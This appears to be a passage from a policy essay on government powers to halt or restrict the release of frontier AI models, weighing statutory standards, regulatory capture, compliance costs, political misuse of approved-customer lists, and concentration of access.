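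Anthropic wants Congress to decide in advance, by statute, when and how the government can stop a model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly criticised the June directive as "arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. A statute would give a company something to appeal against, though it would not guarantee better technical judgements. It might also have to protect speech. The Cato Institute argues that the First Amendment covers many uses of AI. If courts agreed, they would probably expect any licensing agency to set clear standards and decide promptly, as they have expected of film censors.

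Sacks has called the legislative proposals that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published in November "regulatory capture", charging that large companies are asking for rules that only they can afford to follow. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes this argument about the September accord, whose signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If Congress turned the accord into law, smaller rivals would have to build all of these from nothing.

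The arithmetic partly supports this charge. Compliance costs of $20 million are $20 per user for a provider with a million users, but $400 per user for one with 50,000, which is twice what each honest user gains in the worked example. Congress could reduce the problem by exempting small companies or requiring less of them, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act varied its audits with a company's revenue and resources. But a small company with a very dangerous model would still need a thorough audit.

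Supporters of state control argue that powerful models are dangerous. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure that its safeguards were adequate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, Sacks said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". If a model is comparable to a weapon, it would be strange to let its maker alone decide who gets it. But cybersecurity defenders use the same model to repair their systems, so officials who refuse them access also leave those systems exposed.

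Others fear that officials might misuse the power. The James Madison Institute argues that a regulatory choke point will inevitably become "a tool of political power", whatever its designers intended. Trahan wants oversight in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. These objections are compatible with government testing and are strongest against secret lists of approved customers. A government could use such a list to reward friendly companies, and a company left off might never find out why.

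Another worry is that the best models will eventually be limited to governments, the laboratories and a few chosen partners. Altman said on a podcast in August that he feared a handful of companies or people would control AI (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). The June framework moves in that direction by giving the government access first, trusted partners second and everyone else last. So far the public has waited only briefly, less than three weeks for Fable 5 to return and 13 days for GPT-5.6.

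To limit this concentration, the Manhattan Institute proposes giving laboratories antitrust protection to cooperate on security only if they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. More people would then have a model that no company or government could take away, but nobody could recall a model if the evaluators had misjudged its risks.
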